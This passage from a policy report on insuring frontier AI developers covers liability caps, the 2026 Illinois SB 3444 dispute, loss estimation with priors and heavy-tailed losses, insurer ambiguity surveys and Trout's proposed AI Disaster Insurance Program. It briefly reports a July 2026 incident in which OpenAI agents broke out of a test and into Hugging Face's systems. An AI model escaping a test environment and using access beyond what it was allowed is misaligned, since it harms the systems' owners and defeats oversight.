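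The highest estimate is more than 35 times the lowest, and adjusting for inflation would widen the gap. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the estimates range from $60 million to $2.2 billion a year. The difficulty is in estimating p and L. If an accident that exceeds the cap by $100 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year, the cap is worth $1 million a year per reactor, and if the chance is 1 in 10,000, it is worth $10 million. No accident record is long enough to distinguish between these probabilities. Frontier AI has a much shorter record than nuclear power had in 1990, so no one can justify a single figure for the value of an AI liability cap.

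### The 2026 dispute over exemptions

In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that came close to exempting developers from liability for very large harms, which is equivalent to a cap of zero. According to PPC Land, the bill covered death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The developer would owe nothing for such harm if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The Future of Life Institute's bill uses almost the same threshold but has the opposite effect. Ball's plan asks much more of developers than SB 3444 does, since it requires a yearly outside audit, and it gives them less protection in return.

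If SB 3444 had passed, a pool for catastrophic liability would have had almost nothing to insure in Illinois. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was too weak to pass in a state with a record of strict AI laws. An opponent cited a poll in which 90% of people in Illinois rejected an exemption for AI companies, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), though the question was leading.

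OpenAI backed away from the bill's liability safe harbor within weeks. In May it told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444" (Miller 2026, in a later edition of *It's just a bill*). OpenAI said it had supported the bill because it might help to bring state rules into line with national standards. On 22 May the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee, the last action recorded as of June (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*). Illinois did pass a different law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July (WGLT 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It requires yearly independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices (Edinger 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*).

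On 15 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the government should not give AI laboratories a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for". He said the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He repeated this position on CNBC six days later and added that the companies could slow down whenever they liked (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

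There is little public evidence that the companies were still asking for an exemption. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* mentions two possible sources of the claim. One is OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill, which the company had qualified four months earlier. The other is an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". That sounds like relief from antitrust law, which would let competitors talk to each other about safety but would not stop an injured person from suing.

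Bessent's view is also only a statement of policy, and Congress has several other ideas in front of it:

- A Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI firms and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A duty of care is the language of negligence, so such a law might displace a state's strict-liability rule, depending on its final wording.
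- In October a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, as Law360 reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.
- The FRONTIER Act would originally have barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors released an outline under which stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lawsuits for damages are not on that list of duties.

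A pool designed now would face rules that differ by state and could change within a year or two. The most practical response is to define the covered event and set the maximum payment in the pool's own contract. A change in the law would then affect the number of claims but not the most the pool could owe.

### Harm too large for anyone to compensate

Some feared losses would exceed any liability cap, insurance pool or company's assets. In the extreme case, human extinction, nobody would be left to sue or to pay, so the threat of damages cannot deter a developer from taking such a risk.

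Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 to collect the money earlier, through punitive damages (damages beyond what compensates the victim) when a smaller accident shows that a developer was running an uninsurable risk. Suppose a type of accident that does $10 million of damage has a 1% chance of happening each year, and the weakness that causes it also carries a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of $10 trillion in harm. The expected catastrophic harm is $100 million a year. To make the developer bear that through the small accidents, a court would have to add $10 billion ($100 million ÷ 1%) to each $10 million award.

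Trout raises four objections:

1. Courts have never used punitive damages in this way. It might violate the constitutional right to due process and would require a change in doctrine that reached across all of tort law.
2. Smaller harms that are correlated with uninsurable ones may be hard to find.
3. Courts' estimates of the correlation would be improvised, would vary widely from case to case and would miss much of the available information.
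4. The signal to developers would be so indirect and noisy that they might get more from hiring better lawyers than from improving safety.

The constitutional problem is serious. The Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would satisfy due process, and the multiple in the example is 1,000. Suitable accidents look easier to find than they did when Trout wrote. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident is close to the kind of warning Weil had in mind.

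The correlation is the hardest part to estimate. If the jury in the example believed that the chance of catastrophe was 1 in a million, the punitive award would fall from $10 billion to $1 billion, and the jury could not find out which figure was right. A pool should probably not cover such awards. If it did, the developer at fault would share the penalty with every other member, and most of the deterrent would disappear.

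Trout's alternative is a compulsory government indemnity. Each developer would pay a fee before a training run, and the fee would rise with the estimated risk. The fee would still rest on guesses about the same tiny probabilities, but experts would make those guesses at regular intervals and for the whole industry, so developers would know the price while they could still change their plans. The proposal would have to overcome Bessent's objection to the government taking responsibility for what the laboratories build, although he was objecting to a free exemption and Trout would charge for the cover. The government could not pay for extinction either, so any benefit in that case would have to come from the fee, which Trout acknowledges amounts to a tax on risk.

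## Estimating losses with little or no claims history

A fixed maximum payment limits what a pool could owe. To estimate its losses in an average year, the designers need to know how often each type of accident happens (its frequency) and how much one costs (its severity). They would normally try claims records first, then records of similar risks, then models of how an accident could unfold, and finally expert judgment. For frontier AI, they will probably need all four, since each provides only part of the information.

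### Four sources of estimates

Estimating losses from claims history requires many past claims, made under conditions like today's. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, a 2026 paper on insuring AI agents, notes that no systematic claims records exist for them yet. Public databases of AI incidents rarely give costs in dollars, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for an AI insurance industry, and data about AI go out of date within months. A short record without accidents is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If five developers went five years without an accident, the observed frequency would be zero. But if each developer averaged one accident every eight years, there would still be about a 4% chance that none of the five had an accident in that time.

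Comparison with similar risks is more useful for estimating how severe losses will be than how often they will occur. For example, a chatbot that leaks medical records creates much the same legal costs as an employee who leaks them. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* draws on cyber claims for the components of a loss and on reports of software breakdowns for the ways systems fail, but uses neither to estimate how often AI agents will cause losses.

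The comparison is only as reliable as the estimates for the older risk. In 2025, Trout collected published estimates of losses from a catastrophic cyberattack, which ranged from about $24 billion to $1.1 trillion. Much of the spread comes from differing definitions, since the low figure includes only insured losses and the high one includes all economic losses over five years. Trout thinks the estimates may differ by no more than a factor of ten once they measure the same thing, but that could still change a pool's expected losses tenfold.

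An engineering or scenario model breaks an accident into steps and estimates the chance of each. In an invented example, the chance that thieves steal an AI model's weights in a given year is 1 in 20, the chance that they then use the AI to attack a power grid is 1 in 10, and the chance that the attack succeeds is 1 in 10. Multiplying these gives a yearly chance of 1 in 2,000. If every step is actually twice as likely, the chance is 1 in 250, eight times higher. The estimate also leaves out any route to an accident that the people who built the scenario did not think of.

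Designers of a pool for AI risks can test the system itself. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes estimating the frequency of losses from trial runs under ordinary conditions, and the worst plausible severity from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Unlike old claims, both methods examine the current system. But it takes about 3 million runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in a million, and the runs have to resemble real use. A disaster may also still be possible even if a red team fails to cause one.

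Nuclear power offers some evidence about how well models estimate risk. In 1975, a study for the U.S. government estimated one serious reactor accident every 20,000 reactor-years. A 1981 study used insurers' premiums to infer a rate of about one every 400. The accident data that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission analyzed in 1992 were closer to the insurers' figure. Trout treats this as a success for insurers, but it may reflect caution as well as insight. If the premiums still included a surcharge for ambiguity, the inferred rate would be higher than the insurers' real estimate.

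Insurers have done much worse with disasters they had not imagined than with those they had. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks then cost them $32.5 billion. Life insurers had modeled pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, but insurers covering business interruption had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. AI researchers have described many possible disasters, so a pool would be better prepared than insurers were for terrorism in 2001, but nobody can tell how complete the list is.

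When the data needed for a model are missing, the remaining option is to ask experts. Forecasters are usually encouraged to be careful by being paid for accuracy once the outcome is known. Lehmann (2024) explains in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that this doesn't work for catastrophes, because the outcome may be decades away and a bonus would have little value to forecasters after a global disaster.

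One alternative is reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting the median answer of another group. Karger and colleagues tested it in 2021 with 1,284 online participants and ten forecasting tasks. It produced significantly more accurate forecasts than offering no reward for accuracy, and about as accurate forecasts as scoring people against real outcomes. But the participants were predicting the answers of "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, so they had reason to expect the group's answer to be close to the truth. AI developers predicting one another's answers would have less reason to expect that.

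### Combining a belief with a record

These methods rarely agree, so the designers have to choose a starting belief and then revise it as evidence arrives. For an accident that costs $5 billion, they might describe their belief about its yearly frequency with a gamma distribution. This is a curve that spreads probability over all possible frequencies, and two numbers determine it, the shape a and the rate b. Its mean is a ÷ b. If accidents happen at random and at a constant rate, then after k accidents in n developer-years the mean becomes

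(a + k) ÷ (b + n)

A developer-year is one developer operating for one year. In the formula, a starting belief, or prior, with shape *a* and rate *b* has the same effect as an earlier record of *a* accidents in *b* developer-years. Prior A, with shape 1 and rate 50, counts as one accident in 50 developer-years, and Prior B, with shape 1 and rate 10, counts as one in 10.

| Record | Prior A: expected frequency and yearly loss per developer | Prior B: expected frequency and yearly loss per developer |
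|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 in 50, $100 million | 1 in 10, $500 million |
| 25 developer-years, no accident | 1 in 75, $67 million | 1 in 35, $143 million |
| 25 developer-years, one accident | 2 in 75, $133 million | 2 in 35, $286 million |
| 100 developer-years, no accident | 1 in 150, $33 million | 1 in 110, $45 million |

After 25 developer-years, one set of designers expects more than twice the losses that the other does, although both have seen the same record and neither has made a mistake. The starting belief still largely determines the price because the record is short compared with the 50 imaginary developer-years in prior A. A pool of five developers would take 20 years to reach the 100 developer-years in the last row, and the two estimates would still be 36% apart.

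One accident doubles each estimate because both priors contain only one imaginary accident. A designer more confident in the 1-in-50 figure could use a prior with shape 10 and rate 500, which has the same mean. An accident in the first 25 developer-years would then raise the expected loss only from $95 million to $105 million. The choice of prior therefore also determines how much an accident raises the price.

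The formula gives every developer-year the same weight, so a safe year with an old model counts fully as evidence about a new one. That is hard to defend when models change quickly, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the length of the tasks coding agents can complete doubles about every four months. The designers could give each year half the weight of the year after it. Five developers would then never supply more than 10 developer-years' worth of evidence, however long they went without an accident. The estimate would never fall below $83 million under prior A or $250 million under prior B, so experience would never settle the disagreement between the priors. Discounting also only reduces the weight of old evidence. If new models are more dangerous than old ones, the designers have to raise the expected frequency as well, and they can't determine from a safe record how much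 to raise it.

### When the largest accidents dominate the average

A fixed cost of $5 billion made the arithmetic easy, but real accidents vary in size. Losses are heavy-tailed when very large ones are rare but still common enough to make up much of the average. A standard way to describe them is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an accident costs more than x is

(m ÷ x)^α

where m is the smallest possible loss and α sets how quickly large losses become rarer. The lower α is, the heavier the tail. The table takes m as $1 billion.

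| α | Median loss | Average loss | Average payment if the pool pays at most $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.4 billion | $2 billion | $1.95 billion |
| 1.5 | $1.6 billion | $3 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 1.1 | $1.9 billion | $11 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 1 | $2 billion | Infinite | $4.0 billion |

The median hardly changes between rows, so a record of ordinary accidents gives little idea which row is right. When α is 1.1, only about 1 accident in 160 costs more than $100 billion, but those accidents account for 63% of the average cost. About 85% of the time, a record of 25 accidents would include none of them, and its average would be far too low.

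A model can give an infinite average loss even though actual losses are finite. In practice, this means the estimate keeps rising as the designers consider larger disasters. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed if little is done to control extreme risks. Selling more policies might then add exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium income.

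A maximum payment helps with estimation as well as solvency. With a $20 billion limit, the four averages in the last column differ by a factor of about two, so the designers can proceed without knowing α precisely, though they still need to know the frequency.

### How underwriters price what they cannot estimate

Surveys give some idea of how much extra insurers charge when a risk's probability is disputed. *Insurer ambiguity and market failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reported surveys of actuaries (who calculate recommended prices), underwriters (who decide whether to offer cover and at what price) and underwriters at reinsurance companies. Each group priced imaginary risks whose probability was either well established or widely disputed by experts.

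Of 1,165 actuaries who received the first survey, 463 gave valid answers. One scenario was a warranty on 100,000 computers, each with a 1% chance of needing a $100 repair, so the expected loss was $1 per computer. If the computers failed independently, the median price was about $1.05 when the probability of failure was known and $2 when it was disputed. If they would all fail together, the median price was about $1.22 when the probability was known and $11.11 when it was disputed. Only 14 to 22 actuaries priced each version, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Still, the size of the increase suggests that insurance against a fault in one widely used AI model could be expensive, because the losses would be correlated and the probability of a fault is disputed.

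The underwriters' survey received 171 replies from 43 companies. One scenario described a 1% chance of a $1 million claim from a leaking underground storage tank, an expected loss of $10,000. In some versions, the size of the claim was also uncertain, with a best estimate of $1 million within a wider range.

| | Known claim | Uncertain claim |
|---|---|---|
| Known probability | $17,500 | $24,400 |
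| Disputed probability | $27,000 | $32,300 |

All four versions had the same expected loss, but the underwriters charged 85% more when both numbers were uncertain. Even when neither was uncertain, they charged well above the expected loss, although they had been told to leave out expenses and profit.

Only 9% of the reinsurers replied, which makes their prices weak evidence, so Kunreuther and colleagues also interviewed some of them. Reinsurers said they would probably cover a risk on which experts disagreed, perhaps at a higher price. They tended to refuse at any price if they suspected they had not been told something important. Frontier AI developers know far more about their models than any insurer does, so sharing test results with reinsurers might do more to attract cover than commissioning another loss estimate.

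Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, distinguished two kinds of ambiguity, imprecise estimates and conflicting ones. They asked 80 US insurance professionals, mostly actuaries, to price cover for 1,000 homes against flood, hurricane and fire, with a $100,000 claim for each damaged home. Two modeling firms either agreed that the yearly chance of damage was 1%, agreed only that it was between 0.5% and 2%, or disagreed, with one estimating 0.5% and the other 2%. Each participant priced each hazard once and received each kind of advice once.

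For one-year policies, average prices were 25% higher when the firms gave a range and 30% higher when they disagreed. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. Getting experts to agree on a range may therefore do little to lower the price if the range is as wide as their disagreement was.

Averaging could explain much of this increase. The midpoint between 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer with no dislike of ambiguity might charge 25% more. Cabantous and colleagues tested for this by subtracting the expected loss from each price, and still found a significant surcharge. However, their manuscript lists the averaged expected loss as $1,125 per home, when 1.25% of $100,000 is $1,250. If they used the printed figure, the test removed only half of the averaging effect. Together, the surveys provide strong evidence that ambiguity raises prices, but this experiment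 is a poor guide to how much.

None of these surveys involved real money or AI, but they do suggest that a pool should ask everyone to estimate the expected loss and list any safety margin separately. Kunreuther and colleagues warn that an underwriter may add a margin for ambiguity without realizing that the actuary already has. If an actuary, an underwriter and a reinsurer each add 50% in turn, the final price is more than three times the expected loss.

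### The winner's curse

Even unbiased estimates can lead to losses when insurers compete. Take a risk with a true expected loss of $100 million a year, and insurers whose estimates are equally likely to fall anywhere from $50 million to $150 million. The estimates are right on average. But if each insurer offers its own estimate as a price, the buyer takes the cheapest, and the cheapest of n offers averages

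$50 million + $100 million ÷ (n + 1)

The lowest estimate averages $83 million with two bidders, $67 million with five and $59 million with ten. With five bidders, insurers must add a margin of about $33 million to break even. The margin grows with the disagreement between estimates, so it is largest for the risks that insurers understand least.

Competition can push prices down. Trout expects some insurers to underprice AI cover deliberately, to win customers and collect claims data before their rivals. A buyer who sees a low price cannot easily tell whether it reflects better information, a mistake or a plan to raise prices later.

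A single pool doesn't bid against other insurers and can average several estimates, so it needs no margin for the winner's curse between insurers. If joining is voluntary, though, adverse selection can have a similar effect, because developers whose risk the pool has underestimated are more likely to join. An error in the pool's average also affects every member's price at once, and there are no competing prices to check it against.

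### Trout's AI Disaster Insurance Program

In 2024 Trout proposed to collect estimates from the people who know most about the risk, the developers included, and to pay them for honest answers. The AI Disaster Insurance Program is the compulsory government indemnity that Trout prefers to punitive damages. It would work in the following way:

1. Every developer that trains a model above a set level of effective compute must take part. Effective compute is the number of calculations used in training, adjusted for how efficient the training methods are.
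2. A government agency, such as the Department of Homeland Security, describes possible disasters and estimates how much harm each would do.
3. At regular intervals, perhaps yearly, the government asks experts how likely each disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of compute. Developers answer, but independent experts make up the great majority. Insurers and government agencies without a conflict of interest can also take part.
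4. The government turns the answers into a scale of fees, which stays fixed until the next survey.
5. A developer pays a fee for each training run and must have answered the latest survey before it starts one.
6. The government covers the disasters and spends the fees on AI programs in the public interest, including safety research.

If the survey put the chance of a $100 billion disaster at 1 in 1,000 for a certain size of training run, the expected loss would be $100 million per run.

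Trout suggests quadratic financing for the research money, in which the government adds more to projects that many developers support. Under the standard formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project that receives $1 million from each of four developers gets a total of $16 million, while one that receives $4 million from a single developer gets no government money. This rewards research that benefits the whole industry, though developers could exploit it by agreeing to fund one another's projects.

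The fee scale has a weakness that Trout identified in the government's older indemnity program for nuclear plants. That program charged plants according to their maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to be careful about anything except size. A fee that depends only on compute would likewise charge careful and careless developers the same amount for equally large runs. Trout refers to individualized fees but doesn't explain how the survey would produce them.

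#### Paying for honest answers

The payments would follow the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004 for questions whose answers nobody can check. Respondents choose an answer and also predict what share of the others will choose each option. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) describes the two resulting scores. The prediction score penalizes inaccurate predictions. The information score rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

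information score = log(actual share ÷ predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) defines the total payment as the prediction score plus a weight times the information score.

The survey might ask whether the chance of a particular disaster is above 1 in 1,000. If 40% of respondents answer "yes" and the predicted share was 25%, the information score for "yes" is log(40 ÷ 25), or about +0.47 with natural logarithms. The score for "no" is log(60 ÷ 75), or about −0.22, because 60% answered "no" and the predicted share was 75%.

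People do best by answering honestly because their own evidence affects what they expect of others. An engineer who has seen a worrying test result will assume that some other experts have seen similar results. She therefore expects more yes answers than people without that evidence do, so she sees yes as the answer whose frequency the group is most likely to underestimate. Someone with reassuring evidence has the same kind of reason to answer no.

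This reasoning assumes that there are many respondents and that they expect most of the others to be honest. It also assumes that they choose between fixed answers, so the survey would have to divide probabilities into bands. Finally, it assumes that respondents share a starting belief and differ only in the evidence they have seen since. Lehmann points out that survey data often show people starting from very different beliefs. Experts on AI risk may well resemble the holders of priors A and B, who disagreed before seeing any evidence.

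The reward for honesty also shrinks when people already know how others will answer. Prelec identified this limit, and *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) restates it. Because of this limit, Trout would forbid participants from surveying experts themselves shortly before the official survey. Outsiders could still publish their own surveys, and large surveys of AI researchers are already public.

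#### Lying, collusion and the evidence so far

Developers would want to report low risks, because higher estimates mean higher fees. Trout suggests that the government could either make the payments for honesty very large or ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's own fee. The second option is cheaper, but it gives developers a reason to exaggerate the risk, since their answers would affect only their competitors' fees. Having mostly independent respondents limits how much developers can skew the estimate either way.

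Collusion is harder to prevent. Lehmann notes that under the Truth Serum, groups can coordinate on false answers that pay at least as well as honest ones. Gao and colleagues showed in 2014 that this can happen with peer prediction, a related method that also scores people against one another. Online workers played a simple reporting game over many rounds and soon settled on false answers that paid more than honest ones. Workers in a comparison group, who received a fixed fee, were more truthful. The game made coordination unusually easy, but a few developers answering similar questions every year would also have time to learn to coordinate. Trout proposes heavy fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers.

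Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. The existing tests are less informative than they look, because in most of them researchers told participants that honest answers would earn the most but did not explain the scoring. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people asked how much of their earnings they would donate said 77% when the question was hypothetical. A group told that honesty paid best said 47%, close to the 44% that people gave when the donation was real. The assurance clearly brought answers closer to real donations, but it might have done so equally well without Truth Serum scoring.

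Another of their experiments left out the reassurance and only showed people their scores as they went along. Participants gradually claimed to recognize fewer invented names, which is better evidence that the scoring itself encourages honesty. But the experiment was very different from a survey in which a false answer could save a company millions of dollars. Developers could hire economists to study the formula instead of relying on the government's assurance that honest answers were in their interest. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such methods and concluded that nobody could yet recommend them for policy or business.

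The Truth Serum may reveal what experts believe, but those beliefs can still be wrong, and the method cannot supply knowledge of disasters that have never happened. A sensible first trial would compare the Truth Serum with reciprocal scoring and an ordinary survey, using questions about AI incidents whose answers will be known within a year. The government could then see which method produced the most accurate estimates before basing any fees on them.

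## Setting premiums and reserves when the estimate may be wrong

After estimating losses, the designers have to set a price. For rare and very large losses, most of the price pays for capital rather than claims, so cover can be expensive even if everyone agrees that an accident is unlikely.

### From expected loss to premium

A pool that wants to cover its costs charges

premium = (expected loss + cost of capital × capital held) ÷ (1 − expense share)

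The cost of capital is the extra yearly return, above what safe bonds pay, that investors want because a disaster could wipe out their money. The expense share is the part of each premium spent on inspections, claims handling, commissions and taxes.

Suppose a pool faces one possible loss of $5 billion a year. It holds $5 billion of capital so that it can pay at once. Investors want an 8% return on that capital, and expenses take 10% of premiums.

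| Chance of the loss in a year | Expected loss | Yearly cost of capital | Premium | Premium ÷ expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50 million | $400 million | $500 million | 10 |
| 2% | $100 million | $400 million | $556 million | 5.6 |
| 10% | $500 million | $400 million | $1 billion | 2 |

(The figures here don't count premiums toward the $5 billion. If they did, the pool would need slightly less capital, and the premium at 1% would be $463 million.) By contrast, the pool of 100,000 independent members described earlier needs $75 of capital per member. At 8%, that capital adds $6 to an expected loss of $1,000.

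Errors about frequency therefore matter less than errors about size. Doubling the chance of a loss from 1% to 2% raises the premium by 11%, and a tenfold increase, to 10%, doubles it. If the loss could be $10 billion instead of $5 billion, the premium also doubles, and a pool that holds $5 billion can pay only half the claim. This is another reason for a pool to fix its largest payment by contract.

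Frequency matters much more if the pool follows the usual solvency rules. As Kousky (2018) explains, insurers hold enough capital to keep their chance of insolvency below a set level, which is 0.5% a year under European Union rules. If the designers of a pool with a single possible loss put the annual chance of that loss at 0.6%, the pool needs the full $5 billion and a premium of $478 million. If they put it at 0.4%, the pool meets the standard with no capital and can charge $22 million. Nobody can tell a 0.6% chance of a frontier AI accident from a 0.4% chance, so a pool for rare losses should be able to pay the most it has promised, whatever the estimated odds.

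### How the first nuclear insurers chose a price

American insurers faced this problem in 1956, when they formed two pools to cover the liability of nuclear plants. Butler, in *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, admits that their pricing was largely "flying by the seat of your pants". A government study had not helped much. Some experts would not estimate the yearly chance of a serious accident at a large reactor, and others put it anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 billion. Estimates of the property damage ranged from about $500,000 to $7 billion.

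The insurers looked instead at what people paid for similar financial commitments. They considered insurance on New York's suspension bridges and large ocean liners, which are very valuable and seldom lost, but learned nothing conclusive. They also considered what banks charged for committing to lend, which was 0.25% to 0.5% a year, or $150,000 to $300,000 on $60 million. They eventually quoted between $30,500 and $364,000 a year for $60 million of cover. The price for a reactor depended on its type, use, power, location and containment.

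Even if the chance of an accident was 1 in 100,000 a year, the expected loss on such a policy was at most $600 a year. Nearly all of the premium paid insurers for committing money to cover a possible claim.

The highest of these prices was 0.6% of the cover, compared with 10% in the $5 billion example. The example assumes the capital has no other use, whereas the 246 insurers in the two pools each committed a small amount that could also back their other business. A frontier AI pool would be cheaper if it could attract that many insurers, but it isn't close to that yet. Trout reports, from conversations with insurers, that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for a frontier developer would cost about 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber policies. The frontier AI figures were informal indications in 2025, and nobody had paid those prices.

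### The three tests in numbers

With premiums totaling $500 million a year, the $5 billion pool is self-sustaining and sound. But if it has five developers as members, they would pay an average of $100 million each per year to cover a loss expected once a century, and they may decide they can't afford it.

A pool that charged only for the expected loss and expenses would need $56 million a year, or about $11 million per developer. It would save $50 million of that each year and take a century to accumulate $5 billion. Interest of 2% would shorten that to about 55 years, while tax on the unspent premiums would lengthen it. If the loss came after 20 years, the pool would hold about $1 billion before interest, a fifth of what it owed.

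Such a pool could borrow the other $4 billion. At 4% interest, it would owe $160 million a year, more than three times the $50 million it collects for claims, so the debt would grow even without another accident. The federal flood insurance program has also borrowed more than its premiums could repay.

A government can lower the price more openly by promising to pay the largest losses. If the pool covers the first $1 billion and the government covers the rest, the pool needs only $1 billion of capital and can charge $100 million. Taxpayers take on an expected cost of $40 million a year. Charging members for that cost would raise the premium to $144 million.

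| Design | Yearly premium | Self-sustaining? | Sound? | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors supply $5 billion | $500 million | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| The pool saves up from premiums | $56 million | Only if the loss holds off long enough | No | Yes |
| The pool borrows what it lacks | $56 million | No, unless it raises the price | Only with a guaranteed loan | Yes |
| The government pays above $1 billion, without a fee | $100 million | No | Yes | More likely |

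The government's promise costs so much less than investors' capital because a government can borrow after a disaster instead of setting money aside beforehand. But investors would want about $360 million a year to take the same $4 billion risk, so even a fee of $40 million leaves taxpayers bearing the risk without compensation. That is a subsidy if taxpayers should earn a return for taking risks, as investors do. It would certainly be a subsidy if the true chance of the loss were 5%, because the expected cost to taxpayers would be $200 million.

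### Why buyers may refuse a sound price

According to Kousky, the premiums insurers need to cover catastrophes can look too high in years without one. In earlier work, she and Roger Cooke simulated an insurer that had to be able to pay its claims in 99 years out of 100. They based the losses loosely on flood claims in Broward County, Florida, and calculated the premium as a multiple of the expected loss.

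| Losses | 100 policies | 200 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| Slightly correlated (0.04) | 2.17 | 2.10 |
| Slightly correlated, and the worst losses tend to coincide | 3.7 | 3.7 |

In an earlier study, flood claims in different American counties had an average correlation of 0.04. At that correlation, doubling the number of policies hardly lowers the price, and doesn't lower it at all if the worst losses tend to happen together.

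Kousky and Cooke also simulated heavy-tailed losses that tend to coincide. The multiple was 4.34 for 100 policies and 8.69 for 200, so they concluded that a larger pool could be worse. This result is doubtful because the second figure is almost exactly twice the first, as it would be if someone had divided the total for 200 policies by 100 instead of 200. They also warn that their results for this kind of loss could change substantially in a new simulation.

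These multiples are higher than a real insurer would need, because the simulated insurer raises its capital from a single year's premiums. If investors supplied the capital at 8%, the multiple of 3.7 would fall to about 1.2 before expenses. Even then, a pool with one enormous possible loss would have to charge ten times the expected loss in the $5 billion example.

Kousky and Cooke then worked out what a household would pay if it knew the odds and disliked risk. Suppose it could lose a share s of its wealth with probability p. Under a common assumption about risk aversion (logarithmic utility, in which losing 10% of one's wealth hurts equally at any level of wealth), the highest multiple of the expected loss worth paying is

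(1 − (1 − s)^p) ÷ (p × s)

A household with a 1% chance of loss would pay up to 1.4 times the expected loss if half its wealth is at stake, and up to 2.5 times if 90% is. With stronger risk aversion, it would pay three times the expected loss, but only if between 68% and 96% of its wealth was at stake. Kousky and Cooke conclude that people who turn down catastrophe insurance may be choosing sensibly, so explaining the risk to them better won't necessarily increase sales.

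Their model is about homeowners, and companies probably have less reason to pay. Trout treats firms as typically risk-neutral, so they would pay no more than the expected loss. A judgment-proof firm would pay even less. A developer might pay more if customers or investors insisted on insurance. It might also pay more if it privately thought the risk was higher than the pool's estimate, but developers like that are the least desirable buyers for the pool.

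### Refunding what the pool did not need

Since the first price will probably be wrong, the members should agree in advance on how the pool will correct it. The methods differ mainly in who pays if the price was too low.

| Method | Who bears the cost of a price that was too low |
|---|---|
| Refunds of unused premium | The insurers, because the pool can only give money back |
| Premium review | Later members |
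| Benefit cuts | Members or victims in later accidents |
| Calls on the owners of a mutual | Members at the time of the call |
| Claims-made policies | Policyholders, when they renew |
| Total payout limits | Policyholders and victims whose claims come late |

Refunds allow a pool to begin with a cautious price. The nuclear liability pools adopted them in their Industry Credit Rating Plan, which Butler describes. Between 67% and about 75% of each premium went into a fund for losses and the cost of handling claims. The pools kept whatever they did not spend for ten years and then began to return it, one year's share at a time:

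refund for year 1 = (ten years' payments into the fund − ten years' losses) × (year 1 premiums ÷ ten years' premiums)

Suppose the pools collected $100 million over ten years, put $70 million into the fund and paid $10 million in losses. If $4 million of the premiums came in year 1, that year's policyholders would share $2.4 million in proportion to what they had paid. Plants that had accidents would get their share too, because the refund depended on the whole industry's losses. If losses emptied the fund, refunds would stop until it recovered, but the plan did not let the pools charge policyholders extra.

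The plan began as a solution to a tax problem. The unspent money would ordinarily have been taxed as income, and insurers would have had to charge very high premiums to save enough for a catastrophe after tax. The Internal Revenue Service accepted the plan because the money could never belong to the insurers. Butler also valued the plan as an "automatic correction" for prices that turned out to be too high. People outside the industry were already complaining about the prices, and neither they nor the insurers had much evidence.

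Refunds seem to have started roughly on schedule. The timeline in American Nuclear Insurers' *About Us* places the first one between two increases in the policy limit, which Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, date to 1966 and 1969. (American Nuclear Insurers is the successor to the larger of the two pools.)

But waiting ten years for a refund is expensive. To a policyholder that could earn 5% a year elsewhere, a $2.4 million refund paid in ten years is worth about $1.5 million today.

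A pool could also use refunds to build up its own capital. If the $5 billion pool had no investors but still charged $500 million a year, it could save $450 million a year, reach $5 billion in just over 11 years, and then start returning money. The members would have supplied the capital themselves. The pool would need a temporary backstop because the loss would have about a 10% chance of happening before the pool reached $5 billion.

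### Changing the price or the cover

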